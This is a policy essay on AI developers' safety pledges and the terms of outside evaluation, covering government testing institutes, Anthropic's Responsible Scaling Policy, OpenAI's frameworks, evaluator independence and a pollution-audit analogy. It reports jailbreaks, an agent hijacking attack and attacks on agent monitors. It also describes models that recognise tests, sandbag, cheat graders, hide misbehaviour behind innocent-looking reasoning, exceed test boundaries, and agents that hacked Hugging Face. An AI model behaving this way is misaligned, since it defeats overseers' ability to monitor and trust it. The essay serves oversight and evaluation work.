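Some of the pledges involved a particular outside evaluator. At the UK's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release, and Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute to do the testing. Politico reported the following April that only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to pre-release access. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Anthropic did fulfil the pledge later, when it gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release that June.

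In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The testing that followed is the best evidence that voluntary access can produce results. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with a way to hijack the AI agent itself, they built an attack that could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

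The UK institute worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without certain guardrails, and the written reasoning of the internal models that monitor for misuse. The testers attacked the prototypes, attacked them again after OpenAI strengthened them, and submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI wrote this account and chose which collaborations to describe, but the details are specific, and both institutes could have contradicted them.

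The next year the UK institute could not complete that cycle. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which the institute considered the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. The institute's experts had taken six hours to find a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets past a model's safeguards whatever the request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own campaigns with external testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. But the institute was unable to test that version properly, Shakeel Hashim writes in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). He adds that OpenAI's safeguards may well be sound, and that the company would have had no obligation to listen to the institute if they were not.

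OpenAI kept its promise of early access in the sense that the institute saw the model and reported a serious flaw before release. But the public needed to know whether the fix worked, and the only assurance that it did came from OpenAI.

The US programme expanded again on 5 May 2026, when CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and developers may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued, but CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. A commerce department release quoted in Axios' *U.S.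 ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) lists the president's AI action plan among the sources of the new terms. An agreement with a named counterpart can therefore survive a change of government, though the new government may seek different terms.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order directing officials to design a framework by 1 August under which developers may show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) from the lobbying firm BGR, in which a managing director of the firm calls the cut a minor win for the tech industry. Lawyers and reporters disagree about when the 30 days end. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* says they end when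 the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", while the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) says they end at a broader release. On the first reading the government would see a model earlier, since trusted partners get it before the public does.

Either way, 30 days is a maximum. A developer that offered three days, or none, would be within the order's terms. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of models, according to the passage quoted in Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*.

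Developers do not fully control whether they can keep their pledges. The US government blocked early access for the UK institute and lifted the block only in October 2026. While the block was in place, an American company that had sincerely promised the institute early access would have struggled to keep its promise.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known promise in the field was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which was not made to any particular party. Its commitments were conditional. If a model reached a stated level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before it could go on training or deploying such models. Anthropic defined the nearer sets of safeguards in detail and left the later ones largely blank, hoping to fill them in as it learned more.

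Anthropic kept some of its earlier pledges. In May 2025 it activated the safeguards called ASL-3, which include filters that block content useful for chemical and biological weapons. It also promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and in February 2026 it published one for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic has disclosed some lapses too. In 2024 it admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It also made its ASL-3 security standard a little easier to meet just before meeting it. The standard had already excluded insiders compromised by a state from the attackers it had to stop, and an amendment of 14 May 2025 extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders.

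Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

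Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons in the post announcing the new version. Tests had turned out to be less conclusive than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for a single company to build. The post cites a RAND report that describes the security needed to protect model weights from the most capable states as "currently not possible".

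The collective action argument is serious, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors. The promise to pause was valuable mainly because it would hold when those competitors refused to stop. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. If that recollection is accurate, staff encouraged outsiders to rely on a commitment that the board could amend.

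In Anthropic's favour, it had always called the policy a living document, and it rewrote the promise openly instead of breaking it. Stelling and colleagues, who criticise other companies for unexplained changes, cite version 3.0 as a revision with extensive public reasoning. Anthropic also says it has not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it stops and others race ahead. But for anyone relying on the promise, openly revising it shortly before it might become hard to keep has much the same result as breaking it.

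Some conditional promises remain. Anthropic says it will delay development and deployment as needed if it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model able to transform AI research. It will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not matched. Anthropic decides whether either condition applies, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure. In April it added that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses. The training delay that Amodei claimed in November would be an example of such a pause, but nobody could have enforced it.

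Outside evaluation fared better in the revision than pausing did. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It must obtain a public outside review if a report both covers a model able to transform research and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge for themselves. None of its models was that capable in February, though Anthropic said it was already running pilots. Version 3.0 let the company choose the reviewer in consultation with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in appointing directors. Under version 3.2, which dates from late April, the Trust can request a review and must approve the reviewer.

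In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi, who writes the blog thezvi, credits Anthropic with building the ASL-3 safeguards and prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. But he complains that the company has replaced hard barriers to releasing a model with arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable.

In July 2026, reviewers for the AI Safety Index, a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at dangerous thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers still ranked Anthropic first, with a C+.

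### OpenAI's two frameworks

The Preparedness Framework, the older of OpenAI's two documents on severe risks, is a voluntary company policy. Stelling and colleagues gave it half marks for outside review because it provides for third parties to validate security controls and stress-test safeguards, but not to audit whether OpenAI follows the framework.

OpenAI designates its newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as the safety framework that California requires and as the public summary that it owes under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The section on outside input is one paragraph long and does not commit OpenAI to consulting anyone. It begins "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and that input "may include" independent evaluators and stress tests of safeguards.

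The Preparedness Framework also has conditions, so the contrast is smaller than it first appears. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI commits to bringing in outside testers if it judges that a release warrants them and if suitable testers are available. This is still a stronger commitment than "may", because an outsider could at least ask whether OpenAI made the judgement and on what grounds.

OpenAI says the newer document covers baseline legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework, which continues alongside it, covers practices that go further. This is a reasonable way to organise compliance. A voluntary policy that changes with the science would be awkward to use as a legal filing, and OpenAI has not withdrawn anything from the older text.

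The legal document does contain firm commitments, but none about outside evaluators. In it, OpenAI undertakes to reassess the framework at least every 12 months and to publish the reasons for material changes within 30 days. It also says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, although OpenAI itself decides what is acceptable.

California can fine large developers for violating their own frameworks. This gives companies a reason to leave firm promises in a separate voluntary policy, where breaking a promise carries less risk of a fine. Whether OpenAI reasoned this way is unknown, but any company in its position would have the same incentive. Anthropic similarly uses separate compliance documents to address legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

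### What distinguishes the pledges that survived

The table sets some of these pledges side by side. The entries for cost are rough judgements.

| Pledge | Precision | Named counterpart | Cost of keeping it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report models' capabilities (White House, 2023) | Moderate | White House, with no monitoring | Very low | All 16 companies did |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) | High, with a deadline | UK and South Korean governments | Low | 12 of 20 had done so by August 2025 |
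| Report on sabotage risk (Anthropic, 2025) | High | None | Low | Kept for Opus 4.6 |
| ASL-3 safeguards (Anthropic, 2023) | High | None | Moderate | Kept, after a late narrowing |
| Testing by US and UK institutes (OpenAI, from 2024) | Moderate | Both institutes | Moderate | Kept, with a gap at GPT-5.5 |
| External tests of safeguards (xAI, 2025) | Moderate | None | Moderate | Dropped within six months |
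| Pause without adequate safeguards (Anthropic, 2023) | Low for the later levels | None | Potentially very high | Dropped |

Whether a company kept a pledge seems to have depended mostly on whether keeping it would hurt the company more than breaking it. Every company kept the pledge that doubled as marketing, and Anthropic withdrew one that could have pushed it out of the leading group of developers. The frameworks promised in Seoul took little work to produce, but eight companies still failed to produce them. Breaking that promise probably hurt them even less than doing the work would have, because most of the public has never heard of the Seoul commitments and the governments there attached no penalty to breaking them.

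Precise pledges make failures visible, though they don't make a company want to keep its word. Anthropic could report that its tests were three days late only because its policy set a three-month deadline. Readers can see that Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 because both versions list the attackers it covers. Nobody could have detected a similar lapse or change in the later safeguard levels, because Anthropic had never defined them.

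The case for a named counterpart rests mostly on the two government institutes. An institute has staff whose job is to ask for the next model and who notice when it doesn't arrive. But the companies that signed with the US institute in 2024 may have been those already most willing to cooperate, so the agreements might deserve less credit than the table suggests. With GPT-5.5, a counterpart had access but still could not verify the version that mattered.

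Seven pledges are too few to distinguish between these explanations, particularly when much of the evidence comes from the companies. But no burdensome promise in the table stayed intact without someone outside the company to receive it. The employee-level access pledged in September 2026 was burdensome, and at the time no outside party had signed an agreement to receive it.

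## The terms that decide what an outside evaluation is worth

The September offers left most of their terms open. For each term, the table gives invented examples of a strong clause and a weak one. A developer can have honest reasons for a weak clause, particularly in a first trial, but each weak clause also lets the developer hide something.

| Term | Strong clause | Weak clause |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Evaluators may examine any model in training or internal use, and whether the company follows its own safety policies | Evaluators will test the release version of one model |
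| Access | The same models, training records and internal messages as the company's risk staff, plus private interviews | "Appropriate" access to the model and relevant documents |
| Choice of evaluator | An outside body picks from a qualified pool | The company picks the evaluator and approves each team member |
| Payment | A common fund pays a fixed fee, whatever the findings | The company pays, and decides on renewal after reading the report |
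| Conflicts of interest | No shares in the developer and no other significant business with it | The evaluator will "manage" any conflicts |
| Publication | Evaluators publish by a set date, and the company may redact only listed kinds of detail | Publication needs the company's written consent |
| Retaliation | Nobody loses access, funding or a job over a finding or an honest answer | Either side may end the agreement at any time without giving reasons |
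| Duration | Two years, with a published reason for any early end | A six-week pilot |
| Response to findings | The board answers in writing within 30 days, and evaluators re-test any fix | The company will "consider" the findings |

### What evaluators may examine

An outside evaluator can examine a finished model, its training, or the company's behavior. If the agreement covers only the release version of one model, the developer can conceal what happened before release, including incidents like July's attack on Hugging Face.

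Even a good evaluation of a finished model may cover only one question. METR's September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 examined whether the model could speed up AI research and development, and METR expressly left out alignment, as Tom's Guide points out. Someone who heard only that METR had evaluated the model could mistake the evaluation for general approval.

An evaluation with a wider scope can cover systems that customers never use. METR's *Updates* describes how two researchers, one from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR researcher had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. Testing the released versions of ChatGPT or Claude would not have revealed these vulnerabilities.

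If evaluators may examine training, the agreement must also specify who chooses which training run they examine. If the developer chooses, it can leave out a run that worried its own staff.

Checking the company's behaviour requires an audit, usually against its own safety policy. Without one, a developer can skip a test its policy requires without any outsider knowing. thezvi complains that none of the agreements OpenAI signed in November provides for such an audit. OpenAI does sometimes ask outsiders to review its testing methods, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Such a review can catch a badly designed test, but reviewers who don't run the test themselves still depend on the company's results.

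### Levels of access

The lowest level of access is query access, in which an evaluator sends the model prompts and reads the answers, much as a customer does. But recent models often recognise a test, and a model that suspects one may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that studies deception by AI models, lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that speculated in their written reasoning about being in a test environment.

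The next level covers the model's internals. Evaluators can read its written reasoning, try versions without safeguards, compare *checkpoints* (copies saved at different points in training) and, with the deepest access, study the activity inside the network. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would *sandbag*, meaning deliberately do badly, when it understood that a high score might lead its developer to block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, against 0% in the comparison samples. An evaluator who could only query the model would have seen the correct answers but not this reason to be cautious about them.

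Training records show why a model behaves as it does. They include the tasks it practised on, what it did in them and what earned it a reward. If a model attacks the program that grades it, these records may show that earlier cheating earned high scores, in which case the behaviour will probably return. A developer that hands over only some of the records can hide the worst, and evaluators will notice only if they know what should be there. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack noticed gaps in their data. The Indian Express reported that they received a more complete set of transcripts on the last of three visits.

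Conversations with staff are the remaining level. Employees know which records exist and which concerns colleagues raised and then dropped. If the developer chooses whom evaluators may interview, or has a manager sit in, it can hide disagreement among its staff. Some agreements also restrict how evaluators may use the answers. Under one of OpenAI's agreements, evaluators can publish what an employee told them only if the company formally attests to it or they establish it independently.

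Access is worth little if evaluators lack the time and people to use it. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or short of key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A developer could therefore hide a problem by giving evaluators all the material at once, shortly before their deadline.

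Evaluators need some secrecy too. A developer that can read their test prompts could train its next model on them, and the model would then pass without being any safer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outsiders can't fully trust an evaluation unless the evaluators have this protection. Keeping prompts secret from the developer is technically possible, at least for some tests. Google DeepMind researchers wrote of one pilot that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", as quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

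### Choice, payment and conflicts of interest

When a developer chooses its own evaluator, the public can't tell whether it picked the most rigorous candidate or the most agreeable one. If the developer must also approve individual team members, it gets a second chance to exclude people it expects to be difficult. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI has this approval power in many cases. A developer needs to know who is reading its source code, so a better clause would let it reject a person only on stated security grounds.

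An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient, because it will want the next contract. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that this dependence is a particular danger for evaluators because many are small. METR avoids it by taking no payment for its risk assessments. It raised around $71 million in commitments from other sources in the six months to August 2026.

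Developers also give evaluators benefits other than fees. METR uses their models for free and needs their permission to study unreleased ones. It has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A ban on fees would leave that incentive in place.

An evaluator's other business with a developer can create a greater conflict of interest than the evaluation fee. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025 that encourages companies to adopt Claude. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of any one client, so it depends less on Anthropic than a small nonprofit would on its main funder. But it still earns more if customers trust Claude. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)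 says evaluators should not hold the company's shares or depend on it financially or operationally. That standard would exclude a struggling start-up more readily than a prosperous business partner. A weak conflict-of-interest clause lets the developer leave such ties unmentioned, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this one.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in India. Since the 1990s, the state of Gujarat has required certain polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with that regulator to test a different arrangement and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors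 and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of these under new rules for two years, while the rest went on hiring and paying their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly.
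- Independent technical staff revisited a random selection of plants and took the same measurements again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the re-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke). The re-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not.

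Emissions from the plants under the new rules then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others (a standard deviation measures how widely pollution varied among the plants). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

In Gujarat, some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had neither chosen nor paid them. This finding carries over best to AI because arguments about embedded evaluators often focus on whether a particular organisation is trustworthy, and it shows that the same organisation's truthfulness can depend on who hires it.

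A common fund would carry over too. Developers could pay into it in proportion to their revenue or computing power, and someone else could hire the evaluators. This would work even with few evaluators, although the experiment can't show how much a common fund would achieve alone, because the researchers changed several things at once.

Random assignment would be harder because AI has only a handful of evaluators with different skills, whereas Gujarat had many auditors who could all measure smoke. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests what models know about biology, while Apollo looks for deception, so a lottery could assign biology specialists to test for deception. An outside body could still match evaluators to developers, which would at least stop the company being evaluated from choosing its evaluator.

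Re-checking is the weakest part of the analogy. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the number with a legal limit. An AI evaluation has no single correct reading, because the result depends on how hard the evaluator tries and what counts as success. OpenAI's playbook describes a METR test of GPT-5.4 in which the first estimate was that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers discounted the successes that came from cheating. In hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, letting a model process ten times as much text improved its performance by up to 59%. Two honest evaluators could easily disagree by that much, so a mismatch would not prove that either had been lenient.

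A second evaluator could still re-read the same transcripts or repeat part of the analysis, which would catch crude failures. But these checks wouldn't be enough to support tying pay to accuracy, as Gujarat did in the second year.

The fall in emissions may be the result that carries over least to AI. Plants cut their emissions because honest reports went to a regulator that could punish polluters. Under a purely voluntary arrangement, an accurate report on an AI developer goes to no comparable authority, so evaluators might become more truthful without the developer changing anything.

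### Redaction and editorial control

Until recently, outside evaluators often had no right to publish their findings. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes early tests of GPT-4 and Claude that evaluators did under non-disclosure agreements, with neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. METR says nobody should regard those tests as audits.

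A veto over publication is especially hard to detect, since outsiders don't see the reports it stops. Anthropic could block publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of its August risk report, and could redact any part of it. The reviewers, who work for METR, state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's check. They expect different terms in future. Anthropic seems to have behaved well here, but readers know this only because the reviewers disclosed the terms.

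A *redaction right* gives the developer much less control over the report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR test internal models and see private evidence about the risks of their AI agents. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had *editorial control*, so METR wrote its own conclusions.

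The distinction is easy to apply to a customer's name or a password, but much harder to apply to a trade secret that is also evidence of a risk. The Indian Express cites a person familiar with past dealings who said such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions.

Suppose evaluators find that a developer has a new training method that punishes a model whenever its written reasoning looks suspicious. The method cuts costs, and no rival knows about it. But the model has learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while misbehaving as often as before, so the developer's monitoring no longer works. The evaluators could not explain this fault without describing the method.

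With editorial control, the developer could reword the conclusion as a remark about "opportunities to strengthen monitoring". If it had only the right to redact, it could black out the method but would have to leave in the statement that its monitoring misses serious misbehaviour, so the public would still get the warning.

But other researchers would lose the means to check it. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face report, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers don't have to trust their judgement. She adds that competing developers learn about each other's safety work mainly through public reports. In the example, rivals will probably discover the method themselves because it cuts costs, and they would do so without the warning.

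In reply, the developer can make a strong case that it would stop showing evaluators its most valuable methods if they could publish them, and then nobody outside would find the fault. The Hugging Face investigators stood by their findings, but they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted and redacted the report.

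A good clause can reduce the conflict but not remove it. It would list in advance the kinds of detail a developer may redact, and the list would exclude conclusions and estimates of severity. Evaluators could say where they thought a redaction went too far and how it affected their conclusions. METR (2026) did something similar in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, where it saw the unredacted text and assessed the scope of the redactions and the company's reasons for them. For the hardest disputes, a neutral person with access to the full text could decide by a fixed date. Even then, a careful rival would learn from the report that the fault lay in training, and the developer would have to accept that.

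### Retaliation, duration and the duty to respond

An evaluator with an unlimited right to publish may still hold back if the developer can end its access the next day. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". If the contract protects evaluators only weakly against retaliation, they may decide not to pursue some findings, and no list of redactions will show which ones.

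Researchers without any agreement are even more exposed. In 2024 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* announced an open letter whose signatories asked developers for legal and technical protection for good-faith research on their models. ReadWrite reported that the signatories feared companies would ban their accounts or take them to court.

Employees who speak to evaluators also need protection. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. thezvi argues that whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may discourage others from speaking freely.

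Retaliation is hard to prove, because a developer can nearly always give another reason for not renewing a contract. A long fixed term protects evaluators better than a promise not to retaliate, because it gives the developer fewer chances to drop them.

Short engagements also give evaluators less time to find problems. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. According to NPR, SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five days, reduced the scope of its work to fit, and then received only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outsiders often have only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. A developer that sets a short window can also time it to avoid the weeks when it makes its riskiest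 decisions.

The last row of the table concerns what happens after the report. If the company only has to "consider" the findings, it can conceal that it ignored them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions about development. A duty to respond in writing takes little effort to meet and creates a record that outsiders can later compare with what the company did. A duty to obey evaluators would go too far, because they make mistakes and aren't accountable for the consequences. The re-test matters too, as the unverified fix to GPT-5.5 showed.

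### The developers' case for restrictions

Developers have good reasons to restrict what outsiders see, and security is probably the best of them. Every evaluator with access to training code or an unprotected model is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents this year: attackers stole a key for using public models, and attackers systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Testing can also cause accidents. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the boundaries of a test, sometimes in setups with deliberately lowered safeguards.

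The second reason is commercial secrecy. Anthropic considers information on computing power and training commercially sensitive, and a rival could save months by learning which methods failed. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it would rather show evaluators a great deal in private and let them publish reasoned conclusions. This is sensible as long as the evaluators, not the company, write the conclusions.

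Developers also worry about evaluators moving to rivals, because evaluators often work with several companies and would still remember a better training method after the contract ends. The Indian Express lists two precautions that were under discussion in October. Company employees would watch embedded teams as they worked, and an evaluator embedded at one developer could not work at another at the same time.

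Both precautions would damage the evaluation. Staff are unlikely to speak frankly with a colleague watching. A ban on working elsewhere is manageable for individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, the few capable evaluators would soon all be taken. Nobody could then compare developers, as METR did with four of them earlier in 2026. Milder measures include having evaluators work only on the developer's own computers or wait some months before joining a competitor. METR keeps its team at Anthropic walled off from its other staff, according to Clubic.

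The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI developers, takes a more limited view of outsiders' role. Its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add independence of method and supplement the developer's expertise "where appropriate". A routine update may not need a team of embedded evaluators, but if the developer alone decides when a check is appropriate, it can avoid one whenever it expects bad news.

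Security and secrecy mostly justify limits on how evaluators handle information and which details they publish. They are weaker grounds for excluding a whole subject, such as training, or for controlling the evaluators' conclusions. Being more open may also benefit the developer, because evaluators who see little can overestimate a danger as well as miss it, and better access would help the developer correct a false alarm.

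### Competing proposals for standard terms

Several groups have proposed standards for outside evaluation, but they are trying to standardise different things.

Evaluators published their minimum conditions for this work in an open letter in September 2026. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. The letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. It would also bar embedded evaluators from having other significant business with the companies they assess.

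OpenAI's May playbook is about the quality of the tests. It asks evaluators to state whether they are measuring what a model can do, comparing models or testing safeguards. They should also describe the *harness* (the tools and software around the model), the budget, and their checks for anything that might distort the result. These distortions include cheating, sandbagging, refusals, faulty test questions, and answers the model already saw in training.

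This advice is useful, and the open letter does not replace it, because an independent evaluator can still publish a misleading number. But the playbook does not cover payment, the choice of evaluator or the right to publish. A developer could follow all of it while holding a veto over the report. OpenAI also leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, which is central to the intended role of embedded evaluators.

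METR's October proposal for alignment assessments addresses that gap. It describes a broad survey of how a developer's AI agents misbehave and the worst that could plausibly result. For independent experiments, METR would ideally have the same access to infrastructure and code, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agreement with METR is narrower.

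The fourth proposal, "Frontier AI Auditing", came out in January 2026 from AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage founded after leading policy research at OpenAI. He and 47 co-authors argue that credible audits depend on deep and secure access to non-public information. They define four AI Assurance Levels according to how much confidence an audit can support. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems with fairly limited access, similar to the better outside testing done today. Higher levels require longer engagements, more private information and closer examination of the company as a whole. Level 4 is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors, and would be strong enough to support an international treaty.

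A scale like this keeps a modest audit from passing for a thorough one, as long as the public learns the level. But developers could settle at Level 1 and advertise that they have passed an audit. The open letter and AEF-1 instead set a floor, below which evaluators should refuse the work or at least disclose the shortfall. A floor is simpler to enforce, but it gives a developer that already meets it no reason to go further. A contract could use both a scale and a floor.

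A deeper disagreement is over what evaluators should do once they have access. Apollo wants them to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims, much as auditors do in other industries. Cotra considers this premature. She argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to test, and that no company makes claims covering all the important questions. She wants evaluators to form their own hypotheses and gather evidence, as scientists do.

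Each method has a weakness that a developer could exploit. If evaluators check only the developer's claims, the developer can leave out whatever it doesn't want examined. If they investigate freely, they may produce a valuable report without determining whether the developer kept a promise. Precise claims are therefore more useful for making a commitment binding, but open investigation is more likely to find dangers that no one thought to make claims about. An agreement could set aside time for both.

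Unless their contracts forbid it, evaluators can disclose the terms they worked under without waiting for any developer to agree. Readers who know about a weak clause are much less likely to be misled by its effects. *Audit Cards* (2025) draws on 28 earlier works to propose a disclosure checklist that covers who the auditors were, what they examined, their methods and access, the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result. SecureBio already commits to publishing how long it had a model and how any shortage of time or access probably affected its judgement. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose as much as they can by default, and enough for others to repeat the work where feasible.

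## Why it matters when the terms are negotiated

Developers and evaluators could settle these terms within weeks of a pledge, or sign a short agreement and work out the rest over the following years. The argument for settling them early has three premises: pressure on developers is strongest soon after an incident, whoever controls access gets to fill the gaps in a vague promise, and the first contracts become the model for later ones. Each premise has some theoretical support and faces at least one serious objection.

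### Pressure and fallbacks

A party's *fallback* is what it gets if negotiations fail. A party with a better fallback can refuse an offer more easily, so it has a stronger position. In September 2026, a developer that broke off talks with evaluators would have faced legislators, investors and its own worried staff with nothing to show them. A year later, hardly anyone might notice if it broke off talks, which would leave it in a stronger position to refuse the evaluators' terms.

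The mathematician John Nash published the standard model of such bargaining in 1950. Suppose two sides can share 100 units of value if they agree. If they don't, one gets its fallback *a* and the other gets *b*. Nash showed that a settlement that meets a few reasonable conditions, such as wasting nothing and treating identical parties alike, must maximise the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If the first side's share is *x*, that product is (*x* − *a*)(100 − *x* − *b*). It is largest when each side gets its own fallback plus half of what remains:

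*x* = *a* + (100 − *a* − *b*) / 2.

In the table, the "public side" means the evaluators and everyone else who wants strong terms. The figures are invented.

| | Public side's fallback | Company's fallback | Left to share | Public side gets | Company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after an incident | 20 | 10 | 70 | 55 | 45 |
| Once pressure has faded | 5 | 50 | 45 | 27.5 | 72.5 |

The public side loses half its share by waiting, although an agreement is worth the same as before. Most of the loss comes from the company's better fallback. If only the fallback had changed, the public side would have got 35.

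The model leaves out a great deal. It treats the public side as one party, but METR, Congress and worried members of the public want different things. It assumes that each side knows the other's fallback and that both are equally patient. It divides terms like money, although nobody can hold 55% of a right to publish. It fixes the total value at 100, though better tests might make an agreement signed next year more valuable to everyone. It also can't show whether or how fast pressure fades.

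After the attack on Hugging Face, people in the mainstream media who had long dismissed warnings about AI as speculative changed their minds, the writer Jasmine Sun said on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. She said they did so because agents that OpenAI could not control had actually hacked a serious company. But she recalled that in mid-August, a month after the attack, people were aware of the incident but it was not a huge story. Pressure seems to have peaked only after the investigators' reports came out in late August. The best time to negotiate may therefore depend on when the public learns the details, and developers have some influence over that.

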